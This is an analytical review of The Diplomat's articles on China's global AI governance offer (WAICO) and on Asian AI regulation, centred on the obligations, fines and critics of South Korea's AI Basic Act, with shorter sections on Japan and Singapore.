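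The article starts with Xi's call for openness and sharing in AI development. He acknowledged the risks and said that AI must always stay under human control. He wanted different civilisations to learn from each other, and new rules and technical standards to come from consensus, with an important role for the UN. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union.

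The article gives three reasons why this is self-serving. First, China needs the openness it recommends. The article quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says that China wants foreign models, chips, talent and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". Second, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American export controls, but Beijing itself treats trade, data and rare earths as matters of security. Third, according to the article, the norms that China offers poorer countries would ignore human and political rights.

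The article casts doubt on whether any of this will succeed. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries have shown interest. The article still calls on liberal powers to "get their act together" and strengthen AI governance together, including by promoting ethical and responsible use, before China can write the rules.

The first two reasons are fair, but they don't fully support the article's conclusion. Governments usually propose rules that suit them, and a self-serving proposal can still help the countries that accept it. The comparison with the space treaty is also weak, because that treaty was a binding limit on weapons, whereas WAICO, which already has 29 members, offers them training and access to technology. The advice to democracies is the least developed part of the article. It doesn't name an institution they should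 use or a rule they should adopt, and it includes nothing to match the 5,000 training places.

The claim about values matters most, and the article provides little evidence for it. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, makes a better case for it. She argues that the Party's information controls are built into Chinese models, so they spread to other countries along with the models. She also finds that China's global framework stresses sovereignty and cooperation between states, and contains little about anyone other than governments.

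### The replies from China and London

Xiao (2026), vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote *China's vision for global AI governance* for the state broadcaster CGTN just before the conference. Xiao argues that the important divide is increasingly between countries that can shape AI's future and countries that can't, and that export controls on chips and restrictions on data and computing are widening it. Xiao adds that for many poorer countries, AI in health care, schools and farming is a more urgent concern than the dangers of the most advanced models.

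Ren (2025), in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, had made a similar case to American readers. Ren, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants developing countries to have a larger say and describes Beijing's objection to treating AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy. He also presents open-source models such as DeepSeek's as a way for poorer countries to share in the technology.

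Both scholars' arguments can hold even if China benefits. A ministry that can't afford the leading American models may reasonably take a cheap Chinese one without worrying much about Beijing's motives. But neither scholar addresses Wang's point about censorship, and the argument from openness has become harder to make. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reported that Chinese regulators were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models at about the time Xi was asking for wider cooperation. If they impose those limits, China will be restricting AI for reasons similar to those it criticises in Washington, which would support the charge of hypocrisy better than rare earths do.

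In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, James Kynge (2026) gives a less alarmed assessment of China's offer than the one in the July article. He argues that the diplomacy works because the models are good. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, just before the conference opened. It ranked in the top three on one index of model performance and was much cheaper to run than its American rivals. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. Limiting foreign downloads would therefore hurt the diplomacy as well as the business. Kynge also sees a risk for Beijing at home. About 320 million people in China do gig work without proper employment rights, and AI could take many of their jobs. He thinks it is too early to say which country has the better strategy.

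### Did the magazine print both sides?

The Diplomat's other July article on the subject was also critical. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai (2026) of the Hudson Institute in Washington warn that countries will come to depend on Chinese cloud services, models and standards together, and that this will give Beijing political leverage over them. They point to Indonesia, which joined WAICO when Huawei already dominated its 5G network. Unlike the article on the "governance offensive", theirs proposes a response, in which the United States would offer its partners chips, data centres, training and finance as a package, with a dedicated fund to help pay for it. They say this would free countries from dependence, but it's hard to see why a full set of American technology would create so much less dependence than a full set of Chinese technology, and an open-weight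 model that a country runs on its own machines creates less than either.

Both articles pass quickly over safety. The first reports Xi's statement that AI must remain under human control without discussing it further, although this was arguably the newest thing in the speech. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in the DigiChina forum, called it Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broad idea of control, in which people keep their judgment and power, and she saw no clear sign that China's leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers. Kynge says more bluntly that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC.

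Others have been less skeptical of the statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official remarks, including Xi's call to "forestall loss of control", as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international agreement on AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging remarks.

Events in September gave some support to both readings. After American AI executives warned of catastrophe, Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that at about the same time, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay calling for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI. A column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argued that Beijing's more immediate fear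 is of people using AI to tear society apart, rather than of AI acting on its own. Beijing's concern is therefore probably sincere, but mostly about political and social stability. This leaves room for agreement on some dangers, and Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing wants an equal role in setting international standards.

The Diplomat does not seem to have run a piece like Xiao's or MIRI's alongside its two critical ones, though it has published so many articles that one could easily be missed. The imbalance is a pity because Arcesati and Schaefer, who could have corrected it, had both appeared in the magazine in 2023. In July 2026 they gave their more measured views to DigiChina. Schaefer agreed with the critics that WAICO was a bid to compete with the United States and to draw poorer countries towards Chinese technology. But she thought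 the offer was more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, and said she would not believe WAICO was gaining ground until a broader range of countries joined.

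## South Korea's AI Basic Act and other Asian national strategies

The standfirst of Adam Au's article in The Diplomat, *Will Asia Follow the EU Artificial Intelligence Act or Forge Its Own Path?*, describes Asian governments as mostly taking a "wait-and-see approach". The article's illustration is dated 27 December 2021, so it probably came out in the last days of that year.

The EU law, then still a draft, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. Most other uses face few new rules. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), European negotiators provisionally agreed on the text on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. It became law in 2024.

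### Three models to choose from

Au had good reason to expect that Asia might follow, because many Asian countries had modelled their privacy laws on Europe's. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, explained how this happens in *‘Digital Empires’* (Kuo, 2023), an October 2023 Trans-Pacific View interview. Companies often apply European rules everywhere, which Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect", because they want one standard for all their products. Foreign governments also copy the rules into their own laws. She thought the AI Act might spread in the same way.

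Bradford contrasted Europe's "rights-driven" regulation with two other models. The American model is "market-driven" and leaves technology companies largely alone. She thought it was losing support abroad because it had let those companies grow powerful enough to provoke a backlash. China's "state-driven" model serves social stability and the Communist Party's control. It spreads mainly through the networks and surveillance equipment that Chinese companies build in other countries.

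The comparison with privacy was too hopeful. Almost all governments want to protect privacy, but many expect AI to do more good than harm, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect* from CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe. The AI Act is also hard to copy because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law.

Asian governments were already resisting the EU's AI rules when Kuo spoke to Bradford. EU representatives had toured Southeast Asia in early 2023 to promote the rules, and officials in several countries replied that Europe was moving before it understood the technology. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) describes the voluntary guide, similar to an American one, that the region chose instead. *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning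 Post, found a lukewarm response in Japan, India and South Korea too. Au's description was still accurate two years later, including for South Korea.

### The magazine on South Korean AI

The Diplomat covered AI in South Korea before Au's article. In January 2021 it ran a piece by Dongwoo Kim on Luda, a chatbot that had "gone awry" and started a national conversation about AI ethics. In May 2024 Seungmin (Helen) Lee argued in the magazine that South Korea had limited the effect of deepfakes on its parliamentary elections, and asked what others could learn.

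An article from December 2020 shows why readers should look up a contributor's employer. *COVID-19 Underscores the Benefits of South Korea's Artificial Intelligence Push* (Stangarone, 2020) discusses the government's plan to use AI in the recovery from the pandemic. Stangarone worked for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which is registered as a foreign agent with the US Justice Department because a South Korean government think tank funds it. The department's register includes a copy of the article.

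The most substantial of these articles is The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025), by Rajiv Kumar, an academic, and Yihwan Cho, a technology reporter in Seoul. It explains why President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, promised 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) of investment in AI. In South Korea, "sovereign AI" means a strong domestic position at every stage, from chips and electricity to data centres, models and services. The idea's main advocate was Ha Jung-woo, whom Lee hired from the internet company Naver as his chief AI adviser. Ha argued that a country should not run its diplomacy or defence on foreign systems, and that foreign models would never fully absorb Korean culture and law. He also wanted South Korea to help countries in Southeast Asia and the Middle East build their own AI, as a "Third Way" between the United States and China.

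Kumar and Cho cover the domestic opposition well. Many startup founders thought that the race to build the largest models was already lost, and that the money was in specialised products for medicine, law or finance, which they were happy to build on American models. They also feared that the government would favour Naver and LG, because Ha came from Naver and the new science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, came from LG.

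The article is less convincing when it credits DeepSeek with turning sovereign AI from a slogan into policy. It dates the DeepSeek shock to February 2025, but it says that in January the government announced its two main projects, a national computing centre and a competition to build a Korean model. Officials had probably planned both already, and DeepSeek made them easier to defend.

Later events have partly confirmed the founders' fears. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver's team from the model competition and kept Upstage, a startup, though LG also advanced. The article's doubts about money and credibility have held up better. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* points out that nobody knew where the 100 trillion won would come from, and that South Korea ranked fourth-last in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, at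 keeping its AI specialists. The goal may also have changed. *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Lee promised to make the country an "irreplaceable" part of the global AI supply chain at a summit with technology executives in San Francisco in July 2026. Making other countries depend on South Korea is a more realistic aim than self-sufficiency, but it isn't the independence that Ha described.

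Kumar and Cho do not mention the AI Basic Act, although the National Assembly had passed it seven months earlier and Bae's ministry was about to write its detailed rules. Seungmin Lee wrote about the Act, but for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

### What the Act requires

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol's failed declaration of martial law. OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that it merged 19 bills and followed more than four years of discussion, but MLex's *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* calls the process rushed. Both can be true, since the Assembly left many of the difficult details to a later decree. Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025) reports that the Assembly amended the Act in December 2025, before it took effect, to reorganise the presidential AI committee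 and prepare for artificial general intelligence. The Act and the decree came into force on 22 January 2026.

Much of the Act is about promoting the industry, with support for research, data, industrial clusters and small companies. Its main restrictions fall on three kinds of AI:

- "High-impact" AI, meaning systems used where they could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation, shows a list of ten areas, including the assessment of schoolchildren, and an eleventh item that lets the government add more by decree.
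- Generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses it and label what it produces, with a clearer notice for anything that people could mistake for real.
- The largest models. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life once the computation used to train it passes a threshold, which the decree sets at 10^26 operations.

Sources disagree about whether South Korea's AI Basic Act was the world's first comprehensive AI law or the second. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, reports that the South Korean government claimed to be first, while the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, in *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, calls South Korea the "second country after the European Union". The EU passed its law several months earlier, so South Korea's was the second, though it was the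 first from a single country and the first in Asia. The government's claim makes more sense for the date of application, since the EU was phasing in its rules and South Korea started nearly all of its own on one day.

Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* makes the narrower claim that South Korea was the first country with formal safety requirements for the most advanced models. This claim also depends on counting only countries, because the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025 and California's since the start of January 2026.

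### An American hiring tool in Seoul

Suppose an American company sells a Korean supermarket chain a tool that scores job applications. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms that the Act applies even if the company has no office in South Korea. Before launch, the company has to determine whether its tool is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry if it is unsure. The tool probably is high-impact, because the Act's list of high-impact uses covers decisions with a large effect on a person's rights and gives hiring as an example.

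The company must then tell the supermarket that the product uses high-impact AI. The company also needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the tool's results and the main criteria behind them, measures to protect users, people who supervise the system, and records of all this. If the tool also writes rejection letters, the rules on generated text apply to them. The safety duties for the largest models would fall on whoever developed the underlying model.

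A foreign company must also appoint a representative in South Korea if it meets any of the decree's three thresholds: one trillion won in total annual revenue, ten billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. A small vendor of hiring software would not meet any of them.

A company that ignores its duties can be fined at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. (Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill* gives the amount as 3 million won, but its dollar figure matches 30 million.) The ministry can fine a company for failing to notify users or appoint a representative. For most other breaches, it must first order the company to fix the problem, and can fine it only if it refuses. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, breaking the rules for a high-risk system can cost 15 million euros or three percent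 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does the least for the job applicant, who has the most to lose. The "user" it protects is the supermarket, while the applicant is an "affected person." The Act states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but it gives them no procedure for demanding one or appealing against the result. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (Kim Mi-jeong, ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports that twelve lawmakers proposed a bill in September 2026 that would let people ask for an explanation or review of an AI decision. *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era* (Sanjay Kumar, 2026) reports that European and South Korean officials named hiring discrimination among AI's risks to fundamental rights in December.

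### Too weak or too heavy?

Before the Act took effect, critics complained both that its rules left AI "effectively unregulated" and that they were "detrimental to competitiveness", as Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*.

The hiring example and the Luda case both support the first complaint. In 2021 the privacy regulator fined the Luda chatbot's developer about 103 million won, more than three times the maximum under the new Act. The Act is not people's only protection, since privacy law still applies to AI companies and South Korea had separately banned deepfakes in the last 90 days of election campaigns. The government's ethics principles of August 2026 add little. They set out three core values and seven guidelines, but experts told Lee Gyu-lee for *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) that these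 were more a declaration than a set of rules.

Critics who consider the law too heavy object mostly to its uncertainty. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank usually wary of technology regulation, criticized broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" such as the computing threshold, which can cover models that aren't dangerous and miss smaller ones that are. Startups complained to Macao News that the language was vague and that every Korean company had to comply while only the largest foreign ones did. The second claim is legally wrong, because the size threshold only decides who needs a local representative. But it may be true in practice, since the ministry will find it hard to pursue a small foreign company with nobody in the country.

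A startup can therefore spend money on lawyers and paperwork while a rejected applicant gains almost nothing. But the law's maximum fine is $20,000 and no fines apply for a year, so it seems unlikely to do much damage to an industry that expects 100 trillion won of investment. For now, the stronger complaint is that the law does too little for people such as the rejected applicant.

Neither the startups' concerns about the Act nor those of its civil-society critics are prominent in The Diplomat's articles on South Korea. Kumar and Cho took up the startups' side, but they wrote about subsidies, and the founders they describe feared competition from the government. Kim's article on Luda is closer to the civil-society critics' concerns, but it came out five years before the Act applied.

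### Japan and Singapore

The Diplomat's articles on Japan are mainly about how the country can lead. In one, published while Fumio Kishida was prime minister, Daisuke Akimoto argued that Japan could not take a leading role in regulating AI internationally without a legal framework at home. Japan passed one in May 2025, after Kishida left office. The law has no fines and relies on companies to cooperate with government guidance. It may have been enough for diplomacy, but it would be a weak example for a country that wants others to adopt binding rules.

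The light touch was deliberate. In a later article for The Diplomat, Adam Bartley, Aiden Warren and Charles T. Hunt considered whether Japan could become the "world's most AI-friendly country", as its government's slogan puts it, and said its greater efforts matter well beyond East Asia. The slogan is in some tension with Akimoto's goal, because companies tend to find a country friendly when it has few rules, which leaves it few to export.

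Tappy Lung, also writing in The Diplomat, warns that without careful regulation AI will widen the divide between Singaporeans and the country's many migrant labourers. Singapore has preferred voluntary guidance on AI, as Ashurst's *Asia* explains, and this guidance mostly covers how companies build and use their systems. It would not help a migrant worker who loses a job to a system that works perfectly. That problem falls under labour and immigration law, which comparisons with the EU Act usually leave out.

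### Au's description five years later

"Wait and see" was a fair summary of AI regulation in Asia, outside China, for about three years after Au's article. Then, between December 2024 and December 2025, South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Taiwan all passed AI laws. The change was so fast that *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a survey from January 2026, still lists Taiwan's law as a draft. Indonesia still has no law specifically on AI, according to Law.asia, and India decided in late 2025 to rely on guidelines and its existing laws.

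South Korea combined the two options in Au's headline, following Europe and finding another path. It adopted the EU's sorting of AI by risk, its labelling requirements and its extra duties for sensitive uses. It left out the bans and large fines, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out, and added a programme of industrial support. Bradford was therefore partly right about European influence, but the companies the EU most wants to restrain have much less to fear from the Korean law.
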